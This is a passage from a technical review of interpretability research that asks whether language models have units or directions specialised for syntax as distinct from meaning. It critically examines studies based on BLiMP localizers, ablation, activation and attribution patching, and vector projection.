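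The sentences came from BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A typical pair is "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly". As in the language localizer, the researchers took the absolute value of each unit's activity at the last token, ranked the units for each phenomenon by Welch's t, and kept the top 1 percent. A unit at −2 for correct sentences and +2 for incorrect ones would score zero, so the method can miss units that distinguish correct from incorrect sentences only by sign.

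### Consistency across sentences

The researchers split each set of pairs in half and selected units separately in each half. The two selections shared 63 to 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, while two random selections would share 1 percent. In a stricter test with five parts, 21 to 84 percent of the units were selected all five times.

As a further control, the researchers used only correct sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap between halves fell to 1.03 percent. This partly addresses the worry about outlier units, because units that rank highly whatever the labels would have ranked highly here too.

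Finding the same units in both halves of the BLiMP sentences doesn't show that those units respond to grammar. BLiMP builds its sentences from templates, so a unit that responds to a superficial difference between the correct and incorrect versions would be selected in both halves. A better check is whether other test sets select the same units. For subject-verb agreement, the BLiMP units overlapped by 18.3 percent with those from SyntaxGym, and by 9.8 and 6.1 percent with those from two other test sets. These figures are above chance but low for a single grammatical rule. One of the sets had only 40 pairs, which explains some of the mismatch, but the selection clearly depends on the sentences as well as the rule.

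### Damage from ablation

To test whether the models depend on these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs to select the units, ablated them, and tested the models on the other half. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
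|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The main result, an average loss of 7.61 points compared with 1.68, depends heavily on two models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five lost between 0.76 (DeepSeek) and 5.54. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points.

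The last row is a weaker check than it looks because the researchers used one average over all units and layers instead of each unit's own average. In five of the models, that average was almost zero, so the test was nearly the same as the zero ablation. They also compared the selected units only with random ones, so the damage could come from a few outliers.

Ablation did not reduce performance significantly more on phenomena with more consistent units (the correlation was 0.16). A unit can therefore respond reliably to an error without contributing much to the model's preference for the correct sentence. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) reports that manipulating the components it identified raised scores on tests of this kind, which is harder to explain as general damage to the model than a drop in scores would be.

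### Shared units for agreement

Across the 2,211 possible pairs of the 67 phenomena, the overlap between their units ranged from 0.05 to 86.05 percent. BLiMP groups the phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. Three categories stood out, all involving agreement: determiners with nouns ("this book"), verbs with subjects, and anaphors such as "herself" with the person they refer to. The figures are average overlaps in percent.

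| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject-verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Within most other categories, the phenomena shared few units. Phenomena involving quantifiers, such as "every" and "at least", shared only 2.1 percent of their units with each other, less than the 3.0 percent they shared with other grammatical phenomena. Yet each quantifier phenomenon had consistent units of its own. Linguists' categories therefore don't necessarily match how grammar is organized in a model.

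No unit in any model ranked in the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. But one unit in Gemma ranked in the top 1 percent for 52 of them, which is fairly general. A unit that responds moderately to every kind of error could also miss the top 1 percent each time because more specialized units respond more strongly.

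### The word-swap control

Agreement units might respond to any odd word, even one that breaks no grammar rule. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took correct BLiMP sentences and replaced the first noun with another of similar length and frequency. They made a second set by replacing verbs. Each set had 15 pairs per phenomenon, about 1,000 in total. The researchers checked by hand that the swaps changed only the meaning, then selected the units that best separated the original sentences from the altered ones.

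These word-swap units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 percent. In GPT-2 XL, where the top 1 percent is 768 units, the average overlaps would work out as follows:

| Selections compared | Shared units out of 768 |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of agreement | 117 to 178 |
| Agreement and word swaps | 102 |
| Agreement and other grammar | 44 to 63 |
| Two random selections | 8 |

The agreement units overlap more with the units for word swaps than with the units for other grammar. If the agreement units handled syntax and not word meaning, we would expect the opposite. This casts doubt on Kryvosheieva and colleagues' conclusion that these units mainly capture syntactic distinctions.

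One explanation is that agreement errors and word swaps both put an unexpected word in an otherwise normal sentence, while many other errors change the word order or leave something out. Some of the shared units may respond to improbable words in general, a problem that also affects studies of the P600 in people.

The comparison is also uneven, which could raise or lower the 13.33 percent. Each agreement phenomenon has a narrow set of sentences, while the word-swap sets mix sentences from all 67 phenomena. Mixing favours units that respond in many kinds of sentence, and these may overlap more with any selection. But it also adds variation unrelated to the swap, which makes the selection noisier and lowers the overlap. Some swaps may have produced sensible sentences, which would lower it further.

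It would help to measure how much the word-swap units overlap with units for ellipsis or quantifiers. If they overlapped just as much as with agreement units, they would seem to respond to odd sentences in general, not specifically to agreement. It would also help to find units separately in two halves of the word-swap data, because the overlap between the two sets would show the highest overlap that is realistic to expect. If the halves shared only 40 percent of their units, for example, an overlap of 13 percent would be about a third of that maximum.

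The best evidence that some of the units track a grammatical rule comes from two sets of sentences that both test whether a determiner matches its noun. One set creates the mismatch by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, yet they share 86 percent of their units. The shared units therefore can't simply be responding to a change in one particular word.

Determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement share 22 to 23 percent of their units with other kinds of agreement, clearly more than they share with word swaps. Anaphor agreement shares 15.3 percent, barely more than it shares with word swaps. It is reasonable to say that the models have units that respond to agreement errors, and that some of these respond to errors in more than one kind of agreement. But a gap of two to ten points is too small to support calling them syntactic units.

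### Other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma, and report that different kinds of agreement share units in these languages too. The Russian results support this, though less clearly than the English ones. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22 to 26 percent of their units with each other and 16 to 19 percent with other kinds of grammar.

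In Chinese, however, different kinds of agreement shared only 0.5 to 2.5 percent of their units, close to the 1 percent expected by chance. Only phenomena of the same kind overlapped much, sharing 9 to 32 percent. One reason may be that the Chinese materials include agreement between nouns and classifiers, which are words used when counting or pointing to things. The right classifier depends partly on whether the thing is alive and what shape it is, so this agreement involves meaning.

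English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10 percent on average and with Chinese ones by 2 percent. The researchers compared subject-verb agreement across many more languages to see whether similarity explains such differences. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72 percent of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax shared more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). Related languages also tend to share words and endings, so the overlap may partly reflect shared tokens.

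### How grammar units emerge in training

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, tracked how the response to BLiMP errors changed during training. They trained several copies of the smallest GPT-2 from different random starting points and also used saved versions of Pythia, a family of models released for research on training.

Their measure, the Syntactic Sensitivity Index, starts with the difference in a layer's activity between the correct and incorrect sentence of each pair. It then compares these differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

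SSI = average similarity within one phenomenon − average similarity to other phenomena

If the differences for subject-verb agreement had an average similarity of 0.30 to each other and 0.05 to those for other phenomena, the index would be 0.25 (invented numbers). Unlike the method of Kryvosheieva and colleagues, this subtraction removes any response that all errors share, including general surprise. But it also removes the contribution of any unit that serves all of grammar, so the index can't show that no such units exist.

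As accuracy on BLiMP rose during training, the index rose too, but by only 0.02 on average. Ellipsis, as in "She can play the violin, and he can too", became distinct first, mostly in lower layers. Determiner-noun agreement emerged later and peaked in upper layers. Using a different method, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found ellipsis units mainly in the first layers and determiner-noun units mainly in the last ones.

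To find individual units, Duan and colleagues looked for responses that were consistent within a grammatical phenomenon and unusual compared with other phenomena. They selected an average of about 467 of GPT-2's 9,216 units. Setting these to zero raised perplexity on correct sentences by 631 points, while ablating random units had a negligible effect. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. An increase this large means the model has largely lost the ability to predict text, so it doesn't show a specific loss of grammar.

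Two copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting points had very similar profiles across layers, but their top units overlapped by only 1.49 percent. Duan and colleagues infer that the copies use different internal circuits. This doesn't follow, because the same circuit could occupy differently numbered units in each copy.

The researchers also describe a "critical period", because layer profiles in different copies converged after about 16 million tokens. In people, the term means a window after which learning becomes much harder, and convergence alone doesn't show that such a window exists. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a more direct test that suppressed a syntax-related behaviour early in training. The model learned the behaviour as soon as training allowed it, so the paper does not call this a critical period.

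A model's mechanism for a behaviour can also keep changing after the model has learned the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement in eleven Pythia models, all of which learned it within the first 2 percent of training. Afterwards, the number of units needed to control agreement generally fell, and a different attention head often came to carry the subject's number to the verb. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Units selected at one stage of training may therefore have a different role at another, even if the model's scores are the same.

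### Errors and ordinary sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical processing involves more than detecting violations. Their ablations don't separate violation detection from the rest of grammatical processing, because a model would fail the same sentence pairs whether it couldn't work out the right verb form or couldn't detect the wrong one.

An older study shows what a contrast between correct and incorrect sentences can miss. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Theirs had 1,300 units. They ablated each one in turn and tested whether the network still preferred the right verb after beginnings such as "the boys near the car". Two units mattered far more than the rest:

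| Subject and intervening noun | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, then singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | Loss under 10 points |
| Singular, then plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2% | Loss under 10 points | 54.2% |

This is a double dissociation between plural and singular subjects. In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit made little difference. Other units also encode number, but only that of the most recent noun, which is enough when the subject is right next to the verb.

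The researchers could also see how the two units work. An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word by this rule:

C(new) = f × C(old) + i × candidate

The gate f controls how much of the old memory to keep, and the gate i controls how much of the new information, called the candidate, to write. Suppose that the plural unit processes "boys" with f = 0, i = 1 and a candidate of 0.9. Its memory becomes 0.9. If f is then 1 and i is 0 throughout "near the car", the singular noun "car" can't overwrite the memory, which stays at 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the real gates are less exact. Another unit, 1150, tracks whether the main verb is still to come and has strong connections to the number units.

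Unit 776 stores the subject's plural number before the verb appears, so comparing "greet" with "greets" cancels out this activity, as it would in a violation study of people. A localizer that measures activity only at the end of the sentence could miss the unit.

Comparing the beginnings of two correct sentences avoids this. Yao and colleagues used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which need different verb forms but contain no error. In Pythia-1B, they narrowed the main mechanism to 18 units and one attention head. Ten of the units act at the subject and respond strongly when it is plural. The other eight act where the model predicts the verb. Replacing the activity of this set with average values removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb, and 73 percent in sentences from Wikipedia. The set covers only subject-verb agreement in one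 model, and the researchers chose some of the units by hand, but the finding describes how the model processes a correct sentence.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, also used no incorrect sentences. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences and looked for units that contribute to predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. They found such units in every layer. The study had no nonsense words or similar control, so these units could be tracking meaning as much as grammar, as could the neurons that seem to track parts of speech in people.

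## Tracing which units change a model's answer

A unit can respond reliably to grammatical errors without affecting which sentence the model chooses. To find the units that do affect an answer, researchers can change a unit's activity and see whether the answer changes. This approach has produced the clearest evidence so far of specialized units in language models, though most of that evidence is about the difference between language and reasoning.

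### Activation patching

The method needs two inputs that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. After "The keys on the table", a model should predict "are". After "The key on the table", it should predict "is". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the first input but gives one unit the value it had on the second, then lets the later layers compute as usual. The unit's effect is how much this weakens the right answer:

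effect = m(original) − m(original, with z replaced by z′)

Here z is the unit's value for the "keys" sentence, z′ is its value for the "key" sentence, and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Suppose that m is 3.0 before any change (all numbers are invented):

| Unit | z ("keys") | z′ ("key") | m after the swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
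| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0 |

Unit B's activity differs most between the two sentences, so a contrast might rank it first, but the choice of verb doesn't depend on it. Unit C may be essential for predicting any verb at all, but the swap can't reveal this because the unit has the same value in both sentences.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calls activation patching the gold-standard causal test, but the method requires a separate run for every unit. A model with 24 billion parameters can have 1.3 million units inside its layers, so testing them all would take 1.3 million runs for each pair of sentences.

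### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient ∂m/∂z, which is how fast m changes when z changes slightly, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from z to z′:

effect ≈ (z − z′) × ∂m/∂z

If unit A has a gradient of 2.5, the estimate is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.5 = 2.0, which matches the exact effect. The estimate for unit B is zero because its gradient is zero, and the estimate for unit C is zero because its value doesn't change. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the gradient calculation used in training, provide the numbers needed to estimate every unit's effect.

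The estimate fails when the rate isn't constant. For example, a unit might raise m only until its value reaches 0.5. At 0.9 its gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but replacing 0.9 with 0.1 would lower m considerably. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make the method miss important components, and modified it to reduce them.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80 percent of attribution patching's error in GPT-2 to four components, so measuring a few components exactly may correct most of the error. But the method's accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into actions, and in one of them the estimates had almost no correlation with the exact effects (r = 0.09).

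Researchers therefore need to check the estimates by changing the selected units. This reveals units the method selected by mistake, but not units it missed.

### Hierarchical rules and position rules

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller used attribution patching to test whether models use different units for natural grammar than for rules based on counting words. Their study, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, adapts a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues tested German speakers on Italian and Japanese.

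The researchers used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 18 grammars, with three hierarchical rules and three position rules in each of English, Italian and Japanese. Hierarchical rules depend on how words group into phrases, and position rules on where a word stands in the string. Four of the English rules show the difference:

| Rule | Sentence that follows it | Sentence that breaks it |
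|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: subject, verb, object | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical: passive | the song was sung by a boy | the song was sung by boy a |
| Position: "doesn't" comes fifth | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Position: reverse all the words | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

Each prompt gave the model ten labelled examples, five correct and five incorrect, then asked it to judge a new sentence with "Yes" or "No". The researchers later repeated the test with English sentences turned into jabberwocky. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged from the scores they reported for each model and rule, and guessing would score 50.

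| Materials | Hierarchical rules | Position rules |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84 | 63 |
| Italian | 76 | 58 |
| Japanese | 76 | 70 |
| Jabberwocky | 66 | 57 |

The models did significantly better on hierarchical rules in English and Italian, but not in Japanese.

For each grammar, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1 percent. They report that, in all three languages, two hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these units than a hierarchical grammar shared with a position grammar. However, the test statistics for the three languages are identical to the last digit, so they probably come from one pooled calculation, which would not confirm the result in each language separately.

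The researchers then ablated the units by setting them to their average values. In all three languages, ablating the hierarchical units lowered accuracy on hierarchical rules significantly more than ablating the same number of position units or random units. On position rules, however, ablating the position units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the hierarchical units (p = 0.73 in English, 0.33 in Italian and 0.06 in Japanese). The results therefore don't show a double dissociation, although the main text describes selective damage in both directions.

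The models' poor performance on position rules may explain the missing half. A model that scores 58 percent has little accuracy to lose. It may also have no mechanism for the rule, in which case attribution patching would pick out whatever units sway its guesses. Those units would overlap little with the units found for hierarchical rules, even if the model had no specialized units. Comparing only rules that a model can follow would be fairer. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, judged the Japanese position rule for negation with 99 percent accuracy.

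The ablation results also varied between models. Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model lost similar amounts of accuracy whichever set the researchers removed, and the pattern appeared only sometimes in Japanese. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialization increases with model size and training data. That is plausible, but size alone can't explain the variation, because Llama 2 and the Mistral model that did show the pattern both have 7 billion parameters.

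### The jabberwocky test

Hierarchical sentences are also much more common in training data than sentences built on position rules, so the "hierarchical" units might just respond to familiar text. To test this, the researchers replaced the English content words with nonwords to make "jabberwocky" sentences, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". The units for hierarchical English overlapped strongly with those for hierarchical jabberwocky. Ablating the hierarchical English units lowered accuracy on hierarchical jabberwocky significantly more than ablating the English position units (p = 0.004) or random units did.

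These units therefore affect the model's judgment even when the content words are unfamiliar. This is stronger evidence than a response to jabberwocky alone. The design also avoids some of the usual problems with nonwords, because the correct and incorrect versions contain the same ones.

But the units may not process hierarchy. The researchers made every incorrect hierarchical sentence by swapping its last two words, so in English only the incorrect versions end in "a" or "the". A unit that detects a final article would help with all three rules, and it would still work in jabberwocky, which keeps the articles. It could also contribute to the low overlap with position rules, because correct sentences in the reversed grammar end in an article and the same cue would indicate the opposite answer.

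The experiment shows that some units help the model judge the form of sentences without familiar content words, but not that these units represent how phrases nest. Errors in the middle of a sentence, or verbs that disagree with a distant subject, would test this better.

The comparison with people is also doubtful. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that the models' mechanisms are more abstract than human ones, reasoning that the human language areas respond less to jabberwocky and so are not sensitive to it. But the electrode study they cite, by Fedorenko and colleagues, found a response that was weaker but still present, and Kauf and colleagues note that the language areas respond more to jabberwocky than to nonword lists.

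The argument also compares the strength of a response in people with the effect of ablation in models. Jabberwocky affects models too, lowering their accuracy on the hierarchical rules from 84 percent in English to 66 percent. We can't tell from these data whether people or models process language more abstractly.

### Language and reasoning in larger models

Han and colleagues also used attribution patching when they found a separation between language and reasoning in six larger models. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units selected for both divided by the number selected for either. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. In the smallest model, each task's set had 1,311 units, so these averages would mean about 300 shared units within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random sets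 of that size would share one or two units.

They then replaced the units important for one task with their values on the alternative input while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The domains differ considerably:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss within the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
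|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain task pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant.

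Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which might make them use the same units. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 means chance, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while the grouping based on shared units scored 0.78. They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks. In that model, the language tasks were separate from the reasoning tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. The separation therefore seems to depend partly on whether a model can do the tasks.

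The ablation method affected the size of the damage but not the overall pattern. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, swapping the language units lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points, setting them to zero lowered it by 8.5, and setting them to their average lowered it by 6.2. Swapping does more harm because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, whereas averaging mostly removes evidence. The loss in other domains stayed below 1 point with all three methods.

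The researchers also asked this model what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. When they removed a larger set of language units, the answer contained grammatical errors but correct physics. Removing physical reasoning units produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. This is only one example, but it shows the kind of separation seen in the accuracy scores.

### What counts as language

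The language domain mixes syntax with meaning. Six of its eight tasks come from BLiMP. They test subject-verb agreement, three versions of determiner-noun agreement, the choice between "himself" and "herself", and words such as "any" that need a negative context. In the seventh task, the model must give the singular or plural of invented nouns. The eighth tests word meaning: the model must complete "sapphires, and other" with "gems".

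Five of the eight tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so the 9.9 percent overlap may largely reflect units for grammatical number. The average overlap could be this high even if the word-meaning task shared almost no units with the others, because that task is in only 7 of the 28 pairs. Most tests of what a sentence implies about people or objects count as reasoning. Separating these domains is therefore good evidence that language and reasoning use different units, but it can't show whether syntax and word meaning use different units within language.

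### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues had already compared language with other abilities and found a less clear division. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten main tasks. Five were formal tasks similar to Han and colleagues' language tasks, again including one on word meaning. The other five were functional tasks, which used language for other purposes, such as tracking which object is in which box, comparing years or naming a country's capital.

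Instead of taking a fixed share of units, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do most of each task. They ran the model on the original input while giving everything outside the circuit its values from the alternative input. They scored the result as faithfulness:

F = (m_circuit − m_alternative) / (m_full − m_alternative)

Faithfulness depends on three task scores: one with only the circuit working normally, one with the whole model receiving the alternative input, and one with the whole model working normally. If these were 2.8, −4 and 4, faithfulness would be (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.85, the minimum the researchers required. They found the circuits with a version of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error from assuming that the score changes at a constant rate between them.

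The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and other components. Pairs of formal tasks shared a median of 15 percent of their connections, compared with 11 percent both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one of each. This measure gives little evidence that the models have a common network for formal language.

The researchers also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between tasks of different types, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which type supplied the circuit. Even within a type, a circuit usually recovered little of another task's performance. Still, the pattern was regular enough for a clustering method to group all five formal tasks together. The division was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single units.

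The word-meaning task is the most relevant one for separating syntax from meaning. When the researchers grouped tasks by shared connections, subject-verb agreement, negative contexts and invented plurals formed one group, while the word-meaning task joined the tasks about people and objects. Circuit size may explain this more simply than separate mechanisms for grammar and word meaning, because the circuits for word meaning and for the tasks about people and objects were all large, and large circuits tend to overlap more with each other. When the researchers instead grouped tasks by how well each circuit performed the other tasks, word meaning joined the group with subject-verb agreement.

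The two studies probably disagree partly because they selected different amounts of the model. When Han and colleagues increased their selection from 0.1 to 5 percent of units, overlap within domains fell from 4.3 times the overlap across domains to 1.4 times. Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to be large enough to do a task by themselves, and contained 0.7 to 3 percent of connections, or about a quarter of the model when built from whole components. Both results make sense if a few highly influential units are specialized and many less influential ones serve several kinds of task. Han and colleagues also used larger models and included three versions of the same agreement task, which would raise the overlap within language.

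### Why these methods gave clearer results

Attribution patching separated reasoning from language, whereas earlier localizers for reasoning had mostly failed to find specialized units. The most obvious reason is that attribution patching selects units by their effect on the answer. A localizer that only compares activity between conditions can select mostly units like B in the first example, which distinguish the conditions but don't influence the output.

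The input pairs, which change one number in a sum, also target the information that determines the answer, unlike comparisons of hard sums with easy ones. Han and colleagues checked that the inputs in each pair had the same number of tokens and analyzed only tasks that a model could do well.

But Han and colleagues also used larger models, more examples, and units inside the layers instead of the residual stream, and nobody has shown which of these differences matters most. Ranking units by their effect doesn't always help. In Wu and colleagues' study of Chinese and English units, ranking by activity found selective English units in a larger share of models than ranking by estimated effect did.

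The swaps still miss units like unit C. Han and colleagues also measured each unit only at the last token before the answer. They could therefore have missed a unit that detects the plural at "keys" and passes this information on, like the units Yao and colleagues found acting at the subject.

The same method could compare syntax and meaning directly. One group of tasks would use pairs in which only a grammatical feature changes the answer, such as "keys" and "key". Another would use pairs in which only word meaning changes the answer, such as "sapphires" and "sycamores", which call for "gems" and "trees". Researchers could then ablate the units found with each group and test the model on both groups. Han and colleagues already have several tasks of the first kind, but they would need more than one of the second.

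## Separating syntax and meaning as directions instead of units

Ablating one set of units for grammar and another for word meaning can separate the two only if the model represents them in different units, and it may not. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for agreement overlap more with those for word swaps than with those for other grammar. The model could still separate syntax and meaning completely by representing them in different directions, each of which combines many units.

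### Two units and two functions

Suppose a layer has only two units. Let s be 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Let m be 1 if the sentence is about animals and −1 if it is about machines. Unit 1 has the value s + m, and unit 2 has the value s − m.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the units | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, animals | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
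| Plural, machines | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Singular, animals | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Singular, machines | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Each unit depends equally on number and topic. If a researcher sets unit 1 to zero, later layers can use only unit 2. A value of 2 or −2 in unit 2 still determines both properties, but a value of 0 determines neither. Losing either unit therefore impairs both functions equally, so a localizer would find no specialized unit.

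But the sum of the units depends only on number, and their difference only on topic. Removing the direction (1, 1) changes the first row's activity from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which erases the number and preserves the topic. Removing the direction (1, −1) erases the topic and preserves the number. The two directions are therefore doubly dissociated, even though the layer has no specialized units. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each direction with a single unit.

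The directions don't have to be at right angles. If unit 1 were 2s + m and unit 2 were s + m, the directions for number and topic would be only 18 degrees apart. Rotation preserves angles, so no rotation could give each function its own axis. A later layer could still recover s by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, and m by subtracting unit 1 from twice unit 2.

### Syntax and meaning vectors in DeepSeek-V3

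Averaging the two plural sentences in the table cancels out their topics and leaves (1, 1), the direction for number. *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (2021) used this idea to isolate syntax in GPT-2 by averaging the model's activity over random sentences with the same structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) extended the idea to meaning and applied it to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

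They started with about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words, written by another model in 96 part-of-speech patterns. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. To get a syntax vector for a sentence, the researchers averaged the model's activity over other sentences with its pattern. To get a meaning vector, they averaged over its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then removed a vector by projection:

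X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

X is the activity for the sentence, S is the syntax vector, and X·S is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For X = (2, 0) and S = (1, 1), X·S is 2 and |S|² is 2, so the formula subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), as before. Removing the meaning vector works the same way.

Each original sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same pattern but an unrelated meaning, and a paraphrase with a different structure. The researchers measured similarity by checking whether original sentences that were close together in the model's activity had twins that were also close together. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. They also clipped extreme values, which reduces the influence of outlier units.

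Similarity between twins was above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the activity at the last six tokens into one vector, and above 0.4 when they averaged it. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. The model therefore seems to represent the pattern in every layer, but to build a shared representation of meaning as it processes the sentence.

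Removing the syntax vector greatly reduced the similarity between twins, and removing the meaning vector greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the vector of a randomly chosen pattern or sentence. These mismatched vectors reduced similarity less than the matching ones did, except for syntax vectors in the middle layers when the tokens were joined. They don't explain this exception. It may arise because every average also contains whatever all the sentences share, so removing a mismatched vector removes some of that too.

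### Does removing syntax disturb meaning?

Acevedo and colleagues report that removing meaning vectors left the similarity between syntax twins largely intact. But removing syntax vectors significantly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, though by less than removing meaning vectors did. They suggest that removing syntax also removes information about which noun goes with which verb, and that meaning depends on that information.

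Their other tests don't support the second half of this claim. They trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's pattern from the model's activity. They also measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest matches to a sentence. The table shows the best result from any layer, in percent.

| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Meaning removed | Syntax removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
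| DeepSeek-V3 | Identify the pattern | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Find the paraphrase | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Qwen2-7B | Identify the pattern | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | Find the paraphrase | 91 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Identify the pattern | 86 | 86 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Find the paraphrase | 55 | 42 | 64 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find in all three models. This makes sense because the researchers had asked for paraphrases with a different structure, so information about structure makes a sentence less similar to its paraphrase. Whether removing syntax harms meaning therefore depends on the measure, and the asymmetry could be an artefact of comparing neighbours.

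There is better evidence that removing meaning spares syntax, but it comes mainly from the classifier. In the comparison of neighbours, the researchers had translations only of the original sentences, so they removed the original's meaning vector from its twin as well. This left the twin's unrelated meaning mostly in place. The classifier doesn't have this problem, and its accuracy did not fall when meaning was removed.

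The drop to 10 or 1 percent is less impressive than it looks. A linear classifier recognizes a pattern roughly by how far the activity points towards that pattern's average, so removing that average is almost guaranteed to lower the score for the correct answer. A new classifier trained on the altered activity might still find the pattern.

Together, the two vectors account for at most about 40 percent of the activity's squared length in the middle layers, which leaves most of it unexplained. During the training of Pythia-6.9B, the share for syntax peaked very early, at up to about half, while the share for meaning grew later. This difference in timing also suggests that the two are partly separate. But Acevedo and colleagues altered only recorded activity and never had the model generate text from the altered activity, so their results don't show that the model uses the two vectors for different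 purposes.

### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a map to find the directions instead of computing averages. The map Q turns the activity h of a layer into a new list of numbers, z = Qh. One block of z should carry syntax, another should carry meaning, and a third holds everything else. They compared three kinds of map:

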